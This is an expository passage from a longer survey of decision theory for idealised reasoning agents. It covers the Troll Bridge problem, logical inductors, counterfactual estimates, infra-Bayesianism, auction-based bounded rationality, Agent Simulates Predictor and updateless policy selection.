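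A forum post from February 2018 followed up both cases, simplifying the payoffs to 1 for crossing, 0.5 for staying and 0 for an explosion. The author concluded that an inductor whose prices jump to 1 on a proof probably ends up refusing to cross. The standard inductor of Garrabrant and colleagues seems able to end up the same way, because of a loophole in how the algorithm limits each trader's losses. Shares in a proved statement can't lose money, so the budget doesn't limit how many a trader can buy. A small trader can wait for a proof that crossing ends in an explosion, then place a bet large enough to outweigh the rich trader. A proof of the explosion therefore makes the agent stay, as the argument from Löb's theorem requires.

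The loophole also affects the wealthy trader who earlier kept the agent choosing the $5. If a proof that the $10 pays 10 reaches the market before the agent chooses, a small trader can use it to overwhelm the wealthy one. The author therefore rejected the earlier proof that different inductors can settle on different notes, but strongly suspected that a suitable order of proofs could steer any inductor to either note.

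The author then changed the algorithm to limit how many shares a trader can buy or sell at once. Some efficient traders can exploit the new market by betting fast-growing sums on settled statements, so strictly speaking it isn't a logical inductor. The author says every theorem in the 2016 paper still holds for it, because the proofs use only traders whose bets stay small.

With the limit in place, the designer can add a rich trader, the *enforcer*, who buys contracts on the payoff of crossing whenever they cost less than 51 cents. Staying is worth 50 cents, so the agent crosses while the enforcer has money. Traders who want to stop the agent from crossing have to sell contracts for at most 51 cents and pay out a dollar on most crossings, since the bridge blows up only when the agent is exploring. They therefore lose money on average, and if the enforcer starts rich enough, it almost certainly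 never runs out. A proof that crossing ends in an explosion would no longer make the agent stay, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply and the proof never appears.

This result has two gaps. It relies on a theorem about gamblers with unequal fortunes that the author expected to be true but didn't prove. It also assumes that news of explosions doesn't systematically arrive before news of safe crossings, because otherwise the enforcer could run out of money. The author describes the design as a hack and expects that a proper solution won't need exploration.

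In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski objects to this kind of escape. The agent crosses the bridge because its beliefs follow its proofs a little loosely. Tightening them would improve them as beliefs, since a trader could otherwise collect free money, but it would make the decision much worse. He would want a principled reason for the beliefs to be loose at the bridge and strict elsewhere.

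### A learner that only tracks rewards

The simple learners from the end of the last section, which keep a running estimate of the reward from each act, don't use proofs, so a proof can't mislead them. Suppose one of them explores on 1 round in 100, tossing a coin to decide whether to cross, and the troll blows up the bridge if it crosses while exploring. If its first estimate for crossing is well above 0, it crosses on almost every round. It gets 10 each time, apart from an explosion about once in 200 rounds, and its estimate settles near 9.9. If its first estimate is below 0, it crosses only when it explores, always gets −10, and never learns that it could cross safely when it isn't exploring.

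The second learner does badly, but Demski doesn't count this as a real Troll Bridge because the outcome depends on the learner's initial beliefs. The logical agents refuse to cross regardless of their initial beliefs.

We can make the troll harsher, so that he also blows up the bridge under any learner that has no record of safe crossings. Then no learner can ever cross safely, since its first safe crossing would require an earlier one. But a learner that refuses to cross in this case is making no mistake, like someone who keeps a hand out of the fire after being burned every time. Demski's 2021 post turns these two points into a test for a real Troll Bridge, in which the agent refuses to cross whatever its starting beliefs, even though it could cross safely.

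### Is the agent reasoning badly?

One reader of *Troll Bridge* thought the agent's reasoning was sane. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that PA is consistent. PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, so the bridge will blow up, and the agent should not cross. This is Eisenstat's original proof in plain words, and every step is correct for an agent that acts only on proofs.

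Demski replied with an example from chess. Suppose you can force checkmate in four moves by putting your queen in danger. You reason that only poor players put their queen in danger and that a poor player would bungle the next three moves, so you decide against it. This is a bad way to judge a move, because you should look at what it leads to before deciding what it reveals about you. The reader answered that a weak player is right to be wary of moves that tempt weak players. Demski conceded this and narrowed his complaint to cases where an act looks foolish only because the agent expects to act foolishly afterwards, and the agent expects that only because the act looks foolish.

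He also allowed that the proof-based agent might count as sane, since its inability to prove the bridge safe is a separate reason not to cross. He did not extend this to the agent that weighs probabilities, which could cross as a calculated risk. That agent is certain of an explosion only because of a proof that depends on the agent acting on that proof. The version with the tiny explosion supports his view, because ordinary caution wouldn't justify giving up 10 to avoid losing a millionth.

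Another reader distinguished the agent from an observer. An observer who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should conclude that its logic has failed and expect an explosion. The agent shouldn't reason about itself this way while it is still choosing, because it would be treating its own act as evidence. Demski agreed and said this was the problem he was pointing at. Proof-based agents and EDT agents both judge an act by adding it to what they know and seeing what follows, as they would with any other fact.

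One possible fix is to forbid an agent to reason from its act back to its proofs. A commenter tested this with a bridge that is safe exactly when there is a proof that it is safe. The agent could reason that if it crosses, it must have proved the bridge safe, so the bridge is safe and it should cross. The ban would block this reasoning, which seems reasonable. The reply was that the agent doesn't need it, because it can use Löb's theorem to prove this bridge safe without mentioning its own acts.

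### Is the problem unfair?

*Musings on Exploration* rejects exploration for other reasons but calls the Troll Bridge a bad argument against it. Trying acts at random lets an agent separate what its acts cause from what merely goes along with them, and the troll attacks that ability. The post argues that one can build a similar troll for most other ways of exploring. Some learners deliberately overestimate acts they haven't tried, and others add a bonus for what an act would teach them, so the troll can blow up the bridge whenever the bonus is large. Even a person might never learn to cross if the troll reacted to the thought of trying something unusual to see what happens. The post made an exception for Thompson sampling, in which the learner picks a hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and acts as if it were true. A reader objected that this is random too, and the post's author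 then came up with a troll for it.

This objection works against the exploring version, where every agent that explores causes some explosions. It is weaker against the agent with the probability form of the chicken rule, which never uses the rule and could cross without ever meeting the troll. The proof-based version is a fair problem by the definition in the chicken section, because its payoff depends only on the act and on whether PA is consistent, so any two agents that take the same act get the same payoff. The optimality result in that section therefore implies that a proof-based agent with the right extra axiom should succeed. If we add the consistency of PA to its axioms, the agent proves that crossing yields 10 and crosses. But a troll that checks whether the extended system is consistent stops this agent in the same way.

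Demski also considers that the problem may be too hard to solve, and that agents which reason logically may always have this weakness. He doesn't claim that such bridges are common, and uses the example to test theories about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. A designer who expects no trolls could reasonably accept the weakness. But the proofs show that the agent can be certain and wrong about an action it rejects even with the chicken rule, which was meant to prevent that.

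Dropping the rule brings back the spurious proofs, as Benson-Tilsen found for his simple agents, and Demski thinks they would cause trouble far more often than trolls would. Demski instead proposes letting an agent's estimate of what an act would lead to differ from what it has proved about the act, so that the agent could still cross after proving that crossing leads to the explosion.

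## Judging untaken acts without random exploration

A's estimate for crossing the bridge can differ from what A has proved about crossing only if the estimate comes from something other than those proofs. It can come from exploration, but an exploring agent eventually takes every act, including disastrous ones, and the troll can punish it for exploring. A designer can instead compute the estimate from a diagram of how programs depend on one another, or have the agent learn it as a separate kind of belief. A more radical approach never estimates untaken acts and instead judges the advice that recommends them.

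### Setting the program's output by hand

CDT sets only the agent's physical act by hand, which is why it defects against its own copy. Soares and Fallenstein consider moving the cut one step back. They give the algorithm A its own node in the graph, with arrows to every physical act that A determines, so that the acts of the agent and its copy both depend on one node. The procedure is then:

1. For each act a, set the node for A to a, whatever A's code really returns.
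2. Carry the change along the arrows to everything that depends on A's output, and leave the rest as it was.
3. Take the act with the highest expected payoff.

They credit Wei Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky with independently reaching the underlying idea that a decision sets the output of an algorithm, not of one piece of hardware.

With the banknotes, setting the node to 5 gives U = 5 and setting it to 10 gives U = 10, so A takes the $10. This holds even if A has already proved that it will take the $5, because setting the node overrides that result. The calculation also never divides by P(A = a), so A needs no chicken rule.

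The Troll Bridge is also easy if we draw the graph in the natural way. Whether PA is consistent doesn't depend on whether A crosses, so there is no arrow from A to PA. If A assigns probability q to PA being inconsistent, crossing is worth 10(1 − q) − 10q, which is almost 10 when q is one in a billion. The step that Eisenstat blamed, from "A crosses" back to "A's proof search succeeded", runs against the arrows, so A can't take it.

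This makes drawing the graph the hard part. Soares and Fallenstein point out that copies of an agent written in another programming language are hard to recognise, and that recognising copies isn't enough. In their example, A plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that does the same as A 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. With an arrow from A to the opponent, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so A cooperates. Without the arrow, defecting looks better by 1 whatever the opponent does. The opponent isn't a copy of A, so a search for copies would leave the arrow out. In a similar case of theirs, an artificial agent plays against its own programmers, who can predict it with 90% accuracy.

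They also found no rule for which other computations should change when A's output does. A program that copies A 80% of the time mentions A, so its output clearly should change. It is less clear whether the output should change for a program that never mentions A but acts on a rough model of how A behaves. And since A's code returns 10, setting its output to 5 breaks a law of arithmetic, so the designer has to decide which law to break and how far the effects extend.

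People do seem able to reason this way. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have no fast solution even though checking an answer is fast. We can imagine how the internet's cryptography would fail if the conjecture were false, and the story would still seem right after somebody proved the conjecture true. But in ordinary logic everything follows from a falsehood, so no such story is more valid than another. Soares and Fallenstein doubt that a satisfactory general method exists. The graph method seems to work well for the banknotes and the bridge because we can all draw the right graph for them.

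### Counterfactuals as beliefs the agent learns

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski gives up looking for the correct graph. He suggests that an agent may hold almost any beliefs about what its acts would lead to, and that the theory should only supply constraints on them. He compares the problem to inventing probability theory, which rules out some combinations of beliefs but doesn't determine how likely rain is.

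C(S | a) means "if I took act a, S would be true". The one firm requirement is that if C(S | a) holds and the agent takes a, then S is true. A belief about an act can therefore be proved wrong only if the agent takes that act. The agent always takes the act with the best estimated payoff, and has no chicken rule or forced exploration.

This is enough to pass the Troll Bridge. The argument against crossing relied on the step that once PA proves X ("if A crosses, then U = −10"), A's reason for crossing can't be that it looked better. That step fails if A goes by a separate estimate, which can still be 10 after PA proves X. In that case A crossed for a good reason and the bridge stands. A proof of X no longer implies X, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply. Since PA never proves X, A's ordinary conditional expectation for crossing can stay at 10 too, and the two numbers differ only under the supposition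 that PA proves X.

Any separate notion of what an act would lead to, such as graph surgery, blocks the argument in this way. So passing the Troll Bridge problem is weak evidence for any particular theory of counterfactuals. An agent whose separate estimate for crossing is −10 also meets Demski's requirement. It never crosses, so it never sees anything that contradicts its estimate. The same goes for an agent that takes the $5 because it believes taking the $10 would pay nothing.

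### Tying the estimates to conditional expectations

To rule out such beliefs, Demski uses a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one but that together guarantee a loss. He claims he can construct one against any agent whose counterfactual estimate for an act differs from its conditional expectation. Suppose, for example, that the conditional expectation is $4 and the counterfactual estimate is $6.

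- Before the agent chooses, a bookmaker offers it $4.50 for the payoff of the act, and will cancel the deal if the agent does something else. The agent expects the payoff, given the act, to be $4, so it sells.
- As the agent chooses, the bookmaker offers to sell the payoff back for $5.50 as part of taking the act. The agent judges acts by its counterfactual estimates, so it thinks the payoff is worth $6 and buys.

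If the agent takes the act, it loses a dollar whatever the payoff is. Otherwise it breaks even. If the estimates differ the other way, the bookmaker reverses the trades.

Demski concludes that the two numbers should agree, as in EDT, but that the agent shouldn't compute one from the other, because computing them from conditional probabilities brings back the Troll Bridge problem. He wants constraints that bring the two numbers together as the agent gains experience but still let them differ inside a supposition.

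The agent would gain this experience by trying acts for what they may teach it, as AIXI does, rather than through forced exploration. Demski claims that if its estimate and its conditional expectation for the $10 kept differing, the agent would test the $10 repeatedly, as long as it gave enough weight to the future and didn't fear irreversible harm. This is much better than forced exploration that presses a destroy-the-world button once in a hundred rounds. But he presents this claim as a result still to be proved, and an agent that mistakenly thinks the $10 is a trap would never take it.

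### Why the agent may learn the wrong counterfactuals

Demski found a harder problem in a repeated Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, where the small box holds $1 and the big box holds $10 or nothing. Suppose one group of traders in a logical inductor bets on the physical story, in which the boxes are already filled and taking both always adds $1. Another group bets on the logical story, in which taking one box yields $10 and taking both yields $1. Suppose also that the physical group has most of the money.

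When the agent is sure of its act, both groups predict the same payoff for that act, so the market learns nothing. Suppose instead that the agent is undecided, with probability 0.5 on taking one box. It then takes one box and receives $10.

| | Payoff of one box | Payoff of two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Physical story, before the choice | 5 | 6 |
| Logical story, before the choice | 10 | 1 |
| Market price afterwards | 10 | 11 |

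The logical traders were right, but they only roughly break even. They bought the payoff of one box at about 5 and it is now worth 10, so they gain about 5. They also sold the payoff of two boxes at about 6. The physical traders, who still dominate the market, saw that the big box was full and now price that payoff at 11, so the logical traders lose about 5. Nobody will ever observe what two boxes would have paid on that occasion, so the price can stay at 11 forever.

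With the conditional contracts of the earlier sections, the market would have cancelled the bet on two boxes, and the logical traders would have kept their gain. Cancelling bets protected the wealthy trader who kept LIDT on the $5, but here it would protect the traders who are right. Demski looked for a way for the logical traders to come out ahead without cancellation and didn't find one, though he hasn't proved that there is none.

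Demski therefore considers bringing cancellation back in a different form. A trader normally builds a conditional contract out of ordinary shares. Once PA proves that crossing leads to −10, shares in "A crosses and gets 10" become worthless, and so does the contract on crossing. Demski's contract would instead be a bundle that traders can't take apart. A proof alone wouldn't settle it, and a trader who bet on the explosion would profit only if the agent crossed and the bridge blew up, which doesn't happen. This design abandons the ratio formula for conditional probability even where the ratio is well defined. It probably needs the chicken rule again, because a contract on an act of probability zero always ends in a refund. Demski thinks the agent can still pass the Troll Bridge, since it might have crossed because the contract price was high. In the comments he admits that the bundle sounds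 like "a huge hack".

### Objections to Demski's proposal

A commenter proposed a variant in which A's counterfactual estimates come from some system of reasoning, Y, and the troll blows up the bridge if Y is inconsistent. If Y can reason about A's code as PA could, the old argument works inside Y, and A refuses to cross. Demski answers that Y should be far too weak for that, since beliefs about what a program would do if it did something impossible needn't obey logic. The commenter thought it reasonable for an imagined world to contain the consequences of whatever is true in it. He also argued that if some feature of Y did block the argument, we could add that feature to the agent's ordinary logic and do without separate counterfactuals. Demski called a related worry serious, that an agent might learn to reason in something like PA and become vulnerable again. He also thinks the wrong initial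 division of money among the traders could have this effect.

The same commenter asked how the agent is supposed to arrive at its estimate. An agent built with the fixed belief that crossing yields 10 makes the right choice at the bridge, but that belief isn't a theory of counterfactuals. The main weakness seems to be that Demski has described what good estimates would look like, but there is still no method for producing them.

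Two commenters doubted the betting argument. One, who works on infra-Bayesianism, a learning theory described below, asked why an agent should care about bets that its environment never offers. Demski accepted this as a weakness but said such arguments have been very productive, leading to properties that are appealing for other reasons. The other, who had also proposed the changed troll, was uneasy about a bookmaker outside the world in which the agent chooses. Demski doesn't find the Dutch book compelling by itself. He argues that ordinary probabilistic reasoning can do everything we need, so there is little reason to give it up for acts.

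Demski opens the post by calling the problem of counterfactuals mostly settled, apart from some mathematics. He later wrote that he should have put this more modestly.

### Giving the act to the traders as an input

A separate estimate could also come from a logical inductor with a small change to its traders. Benson-Tilsen, in *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, passes each trader a possible act along with the usual prices. ("Garrabrant inductor" is another name for a logical inductor.) On each day:

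1. For every act a, the agent tells all the traders that its act is a, collects their trades and computes a full set of prices. This gives one set of beliefs for each act.
2. It works out its expected payoff under each set and takes the act with the highest.
3. The market then adjusts the traders' budgets using only the trades they made when they were told the act that the agent really took.

This scheme never divides by the probability of an act, so the agent has an estimate for the $10 even when it is certain to take the $5. The problem is that the market scores only the prediction for the act the agent takes. A rich trader can correctly predict 0.5 when told "the $5" and falsely predict 0 when told "the $10". The agent then takes the $5, and the false prediction is never scored. The wealthy trader in the earlier scheme was protected in a similar way, because the market refunded his bets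 on the untaken act. Benson-Tilsen expects the scheme to suffer from spurious counterfactuals and presents it as a natural baseline.

He doesn't discuss the Troll Bridge, and the design doesn't settle it. Traders who are told "cross" may combine that with a proof that crossing ends in an explosion, in which case the agent doesn't cross. If richer traders ignore the proof and predict a payoff of 10, the agent crosses and their prediction is correct. The design allows estimates for untaken acts, but gives no reason to expect good ones unless the agent sometimes takes those acts.

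### Giving the best payoff to impossible cases

*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, describes an agent that can't narrow the world down to one probability distribution. The agent's hypothesis is a set of possible environments, and it judges each policy by the lowest expected payoff across the set. To handle predictors, Kosoy and Appel add the Nirvana trick. For each forecast the predictor could make, the set contains an environment with that forecast built in. If the agent acts against the forecast, it gets the best possible payoff in that environment.

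In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, this gives:

| | The predictor expected one box | The predictor expected two boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | Best possible payoff | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | Best possible payoff | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent takes one box. The predictor is always right, so the cases where it is wrong can't happen. Those cases have the best possible payoff, so they are never the worst case for an act. The agent therefore judges each act by its payoff when the forecast is correct, and never has to consider what would happen if a perfect predictor were wrong.

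In the banknote example, taking the $5 is worth 5 in the worst case and taking the $10 is worth 10. Suppose the agent drops one of the forecasts because it is certain that it will take the $5. Taking the $10 now contradicts the only remaining forecast and promises the best possible payoff, so the agent takes it, as the chicken rule would require. Benson-Tilsen's rule of first checking whether an act has an infinite payoff had the same effect. If the agent is only nearly certain, the $10 still promises almost the best payoff on average, which gives the rule of taking any act whose probability falls below ε. The trick is supposed to explain both the chicken rule and exploration in this way, since both stop an agent from rejecting an act based on cases in which it doesn't take the act.

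The explanation also shows why the older rules fail. An agent that averages over forecasts and is sure it will take one box would be drawn to take both, because that contradicts the forecast. This is how Demski's exploring agents lost the full box when both boxes were transparent. The worst-case rule avoids this failure by keeping every forecast in the set, however sure the agent is of its own choice.

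Suppose the troll blows up the bridge only when the agent crosses after being certain that it wouldn't. Under the trick, crossing against the forecast counts as the best case, crossing as forecast is worth 10, and staying is worth 0, so the agent crosses. The trick doesn't help with a troll who checks whether PA is consistent, because his behavior doesn't depend on a forecast. If the agent's set of environments includes one in which PA is inconsistent, crossing is worth −10 in the worst case, and caution rather than Löb's theorem keeps the agent from crossing. If the agent instead assigns the inconsistency a fixed small probability, it crosses.

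In 2021, Demski thought it wasn't clear how to pose an interesting Troll Bridge to an infra-Bayesian agent, because its beliefs don't have to follow proofs. He expected such agents to handle the problem, since they would eventually discard any hypothesis that did badly at the bridge, but he thought they would teach us little about the correct reasoning. The infra-Bayesian commenter suggested trying a version with its own modal logic but didn't know what the result would be.

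The trick only removes the cases that contradict a forecast. It doesn't correct an ordinary false belief, such as that the $10 is a forgery, so the agent still has to try the note to find out. According to the commenter, the absence of irreversible traps is enough for the agent to learn. If the world fits one of the agent's hypotheses, the agent should eventually do at least as well as that hypothesis guarantees. In 2021, however, feasible algorithms with such guarantees existed only for very small classes of environment. The designer also has to specify in advance what the predictor can forecast, which may be a whole policy rather than one act.

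### Testing advice instead of acts

All these methods put a value on an act the agent doesn't take. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, leave that value undefined. Their agent faces a long series of decisions with rewards between 0 and 1. Each time it picks an act and states an estimate of the reward it will get. A *hypothesis* is a program that does the same thing. It recommends an act and promises a reward. The agent is rational, in their sense, if it meets two conditions:

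- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it receives.
- Suppose a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate on infinitely many rounds. Then the agent must have tested the hypothesis by following its recommendation, and the rewards in those tests must have fallen short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

An agent may reject an offer that promises a high reward only after it has accepted the offer and received less than promised. If the offer keeps coming, the agent may go on rejecting it only if accepting it now and then keeps yielding less than promised.

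Suppose taking the $5 gives a reward of 0.5 and taking the $10 gives a reward of 1. One hypothesis recommends taking the $10 and promises a reward of 1. Whenever the agent tests this hypothesis, it gets the promised reward, so the hypothesis's shortfall is always 0. The agent may therefore estimate less than 1 on only finitely many rounds. Since its estimates can't exceed its rewards on average, its average reward must approach 1, and the share of rounds on which it doesn't take the $10 must approach 0. Oesterheld and colleagues prove this for any act with a guaranteed reward that a quick program can identify.

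They build such an agent with an auction among hypotheses. Each hypothesis has some wealth and bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The agent takes the action the highest bidder recommends and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and collects the actual reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, for example 1/(n·i²) for the ith hypothesis on round n. Each hypothesis's allowance adds up to an unlimited amount over time, while the total allowance paid per round shrinks to zero.

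In a logical inductor, the wealthy trader kept the agent on the $5 by pushing down the price of the $10. This can't happen in an auction, because a hypothesis can't bid against an act and can only outbid the others by promising more. A hypothesis that favours the $5 would need to promise more than 1 to beat an accurate bid of 1 on the $10, and the rules don't allow that. If it bids 0.9 while the accurate hypothesis is still saving up, it loses 0.4 every time it wins, because the $5 is worth only 0.5.

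### In what sense this is still exploration

The agent never randomises, and Oesterheld and colleagues think it implausible to require a rational agent to do so. In their example, a safe act pays 0.5, and a risky act pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe act and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew every logical consequence of its beliefs would want whichever act it wasn't going to take, so no such agent can exist. A common standard in learning theory requires an agent to do nearly as well as the best act it passed up. When the agent takes the safe act, that means nearly matching the 1 that the risky act "would have paid", and no deterministic agent can meet the standard here. Under the auction, the risky act pays 0 every time the agent takes it and the safe act pays the promised 0.5, so the agent settles on the safe act.

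The agent still tries acts that look bad. Suppose the notes pay 0.4 and 0.8 instead, and the first hypothesis on the list keeps recommending the $5 with a promise of 0.9. The agent has to keep testing this hypothesis forever, but the tests are rare. Over the first million rounds the hypothesis receives an allowance of about 14 in total, and once the $10 attracts bids of 0.8, each win reduces that allowance by at least 0.4. It can therefore force at most about 36 tests, whereas exploring at a rate of 1% would have produced 10,000 exploring rounds. This testing differs from the exploration in earlier sections in three ways. The agent tries an act only if some hypothesis promises a good reward, the rate of trying falls to zero, and the agent tests a rule for acting over many rounds. But if the act is drinking poison, the criterion still requires the agent to keep doing it for as long as some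 hypothesis recommends it and promises enough. The theory avoids this only by assuming that the agent cares about the present round alone.

Low rates also slow learning. With the same allowances, suppose the first nine hypotheses on the list recommend the $5 and promise 0.5, and the tenth is the first to recommend the $10. The tenth needs more than 0.5 to win an auction, and accumulating that much takes over 10²¹ rounds. A different allowance would speed this up for some hypotheses and slow it down for others. Except in trivial cases, the agent also needs somewhat more computing time than the hypotheses it tests.

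The paper's main text doesn't discuss the Troll Bridge, but its guarantee covers the version in which the troll acts only if PA is inconsistent. A safe crossing scores 1, staying scores 0.5 and an explosion scores 0. If PA is consistent, every crossing scores 1, so the agent eventually crosses almost every time. A proof that crossing ends in an explosion can't stop it, because proofs influence only what hypotheses promise, and the hypothesis that promises 1 keeps winning the auction. If the troll instead blows up the bridge whenever a hypothesis without a record of safe crossings wins the auction, no hypothesis ever builds up a record and the agent mostly stays. This version resembles the harsh troll that Demski set aside earlier, where refusing to cross is not a mistake.

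In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the agent learns to take one box because doing so always pays the million. Random exploration prevented this result when the market was the predictor. The guarantee requires one-boxing to pay well during the tests, so the predictor must be able to foresee them. A predictor that can run the auction can foresee them, since nothing in the auction is random.

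Two such agents can also learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, although each cares only about the present round. If each gets 2 when both cooperate and 1 when both defect, the theorem shows that agents of this kind can settle arbitrarily close to any mixture of outcomes that gives both players more than 1. Conversely, it guarantees only that each will average at least 1, which is what they get by always defecting.

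## Choosing a policy from earlier, weaker beliefs

The agents described so far use everything they have computed by the time they choose. They can lose money this way when a predictor is involved, because an agent that has already worked out the prediction sees no link between it and its own choice. An agent could instead choose using its beliefs from an earlier stage of its computation, when it was still uncertain about both its own output and the prediction.

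### Agent Simulates Predictor

Gary Drescher proposed the standard case in April 2010, and Slepnev posted it on LessWrong in *Example decision theory problem* (2011). It is Newcomb's problem with a predictor that has much less computing power than the agent. The predictor can't run the agent's program to the end, so it reasons about the code in general terms. The agent runs the predictor's program to the end before choosing.

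Once the agent knows what is in the opaque box, it takes both boxes, because doing so gets it $1,000 more whether that box is full or empty. The predictor can follow this short argument without simulating anything, so it leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets $1,000. With less computing power, the agent might have taken only the opaque box and received $1 million.

The problem is consistent, although one reader thought it contradicted itself because the predictor foresees the agent's choice and yet its prediction stays the same whatever the agent does. The predictor's program has only one output, "both boxes", which is correct. If the agent makes a mistake, it is in holding this output fixed while comparing its own acts.

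*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (2015) gives a proof, using a model by Slepnev. It involves PA and ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are strong enough to prove that PA is sound. The agent searches through PA proofs of any length. It looks for a proof that one of its acts yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, and takes the first act it finds. The predictor searches only ZFC proofs of at most N symbols, and fills the box if it finds a proof that the agent takes one box. For large enough N:

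1. The predictor's search is finite, so PA can check the whole run and prove how it ends.
2. If the predictor fills the box, PA proves that taking both yields $1,001,000. The agent looks for this payoff first, so it takes both.
3. If the predictor leaves the box empty, PA proves that taking both yields $1,000, and it proves nothing better about either act. The agent takes both.
4. ZFC has a short proof of all this, so the predictor finds a proof that the agent takes both boxes and leaves the opaque one empty.

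Step 3 depends on what PA doesn't prove. PA can't establish that about itself, but ZFC can.

The outcome changes if the two programs swap proof systems, so that the predictor searches all PA proofs and the agent searches ZFC proofs up to a limit. The agent can't simulate an endless search, but it can prove that PA will be right about what it does. It therefore proves that taking one box yields $1,000,000, and it takes one box.

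A commenter pointed out that in the losing version the agent can't prove from its axioms that the predictor's system is consistent, so it is arguably right to take both boxes. The commenter still found it worrying that PA proves that taking one box yields nothing but doesn't prove that it yields a million.

Others have called the problem unfair because a weak predictor can follow general reasoning but not a long simulation, so the payoff seems to depend on how the agent thinks. One reply is to imagine a long series of such problems in which the predictor is a logical inductor that has seen all the earlier rounds. The predictor would learn whether the agent takes one box, regardless of the agent's source code, so only the agent's behaviour would matter.

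One proposed solution added noise to the agent's choice, but its author withdrew it as flawed. An agent that has already computed what is in the box still expects $1,000 more from taking both boxes, however noisy its choice is.

### A bit the agent is better off not seeing

Garrabrant's second obstacle for logical inductors has the same structure, but the harmful knowledge is an observation. In his earlier example, the market itself was the predictor and couldn't foresee the agent's exploration. Now the predictor Q is a far more powerful inductor that can. But on each day n there is a fair random bit bₙ, either 0 or 1, that the agent sees before choosing and Q learns only much later. The payoff is

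Uₙ = (Aₙ + bₙ · 100 · Qₙ(Aₙ = 5 | bₙ = 0)) / 1,000.

When the bit is 1, the agent gets a large reward if Q expects that it would have taken the $5 had the bit been 0. If Q predicts perfectly, the possible policies earn:

| Policy | Payoff if b = 0 | Payoff if b = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the $10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Always take the $5 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.055 |
| Take the $5 only if b = 0 | 0.005 | 0.110 | 0.0575 |
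| Take the $5 only if b = 1 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.0075 |

An agent that sees a 0 gets no reward from Q, so it takes the $10. An agent that sees a 1 can no longer affect what it would have done on seeing a 0, so it takes the $10 too. Taking the $10 in both cases earns 0.010 on average, less than a fifth of what the best policy earns. If the agent couldn't see the bit, it would learn to take the $5 and earn 0.055.

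The problem is related to *counterfactual mugging*, which Nesov published in 2009. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks you for $10, and on tails it gives you $100 if you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average, but once you have seen heads, paying only costs you $10.

Garrabrant thinks such situations are common. Someone who wants to be able to keep secrets should sometimes refuse to answer even when they have nothing to hide, because otherwise a refusal gives the secret away. This makes them worse off when they have no secret. Garrabrant also worries that the agent will want to change itself. Before it sees the bit, it can work out that it will take the $10 either way, and it would rather commit to taking the $5 on a 0.

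A defender of CDT can accept this and still say that the agent chooses correctly at each step. The philosopher Will MacAskill has similarly argued that defecting may be the right act in a Prisoner's Dilemma even if it is right to be the sort of person who cooperates. Demski rejects this distinction because he sees an agent as a set of related decisions with a common purpose. The disagreement matters less to the designer of A, who is choosing a program and can see what each one earns in the last column of the table.

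### Going back to the prior

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, picks the response that is best according to the agent's earlier beliefs. The agent keeps its *prior*, the probabilities it had before it observed anything, and uses the observation only to identify which response it needs. In Garrabrant's example, the prior gives each value of the bit a probability of ½, so a UDT agent takes the $5 only when the bit is 0.

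Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, describe two versions. With all expectations taken from the prior, they are:

- UDT 1.0, which responds to observation o with the act a that has the highest E(U | my response to o is a);
- UDT 1.1, which adopts the policy π that has the highest E(U | my policy is π).

Choosing a whole policy instead of one action at a time matters when the agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time and asks again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. UDT 1.1 compares whole policies, so it presses green twice. UDT 1.0 considers one press at a time. If it assigns prior probability q to pressing red on the other occasion, red is worth 5q and green is worth 10(1 − q), so it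 presses red whenever q is above ⅔.

Neither version works directly with a logical inductor. A Bayesian agent gets its later beliefs by conditioning its prior on what it has observed, so it can always return to that prior. An inductor's later prices don't come from conditioning its early ones, and its early prices can be almost anything. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent also has to disregard the result of a computation rather than an observation.

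### Demski's policy selection

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski uses an early stage of the market in place of the prior. On day n, the agent does the following:

1. It runs the inductor only as far as a much earlier stage, f(n).
2. For each policy on a list, it uses the prices of that stage to estimate its payoff given that it adopts the policy. A policy here is a program that reads the prices of day n and returns an act.
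3. It adopts the policy with the highest estimate.
4. It runs the inductor on to stage n, gives the policy the new prices and takes the act that the policy returns.

The agent chooses its policy at stage f(n), but the policy can use all of the agent's later computation. One available policy is to take the act with the highest expected payoff at today's prices, so the agent can still behave like LIDT when that looks best from stage f(n).

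The early market has to price statements about day n. Writing n down takes only about log n symbols, so Demski assumes a stronger inductor than usual, one that even traders with exponential running time can't exploit. The list of policies also has to grow slowly. The policy with the highest estimate is often one the market has overrated by chance. A trader can correct this by betting against all the leading policies at once, but only if there are few enough to check.

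The agent still explores, by occasionally adopting a policy at random. The early market can't predict when it will explore, but anyone who can run the market a little further can. This is why the method succeeds in Agent Simulates Predictor. If f(n) is small enough, the predictor can work out which policy the agent has adopted, even on exploring days. The early market can't yet compute the prediction, so it learns that the box tends to be full when the agent adopts a policy of taking one box. If the predictor fills the box whenever the agent is at least 95% likely to take one box, the agent takes one box slightly more than 95% of the time.

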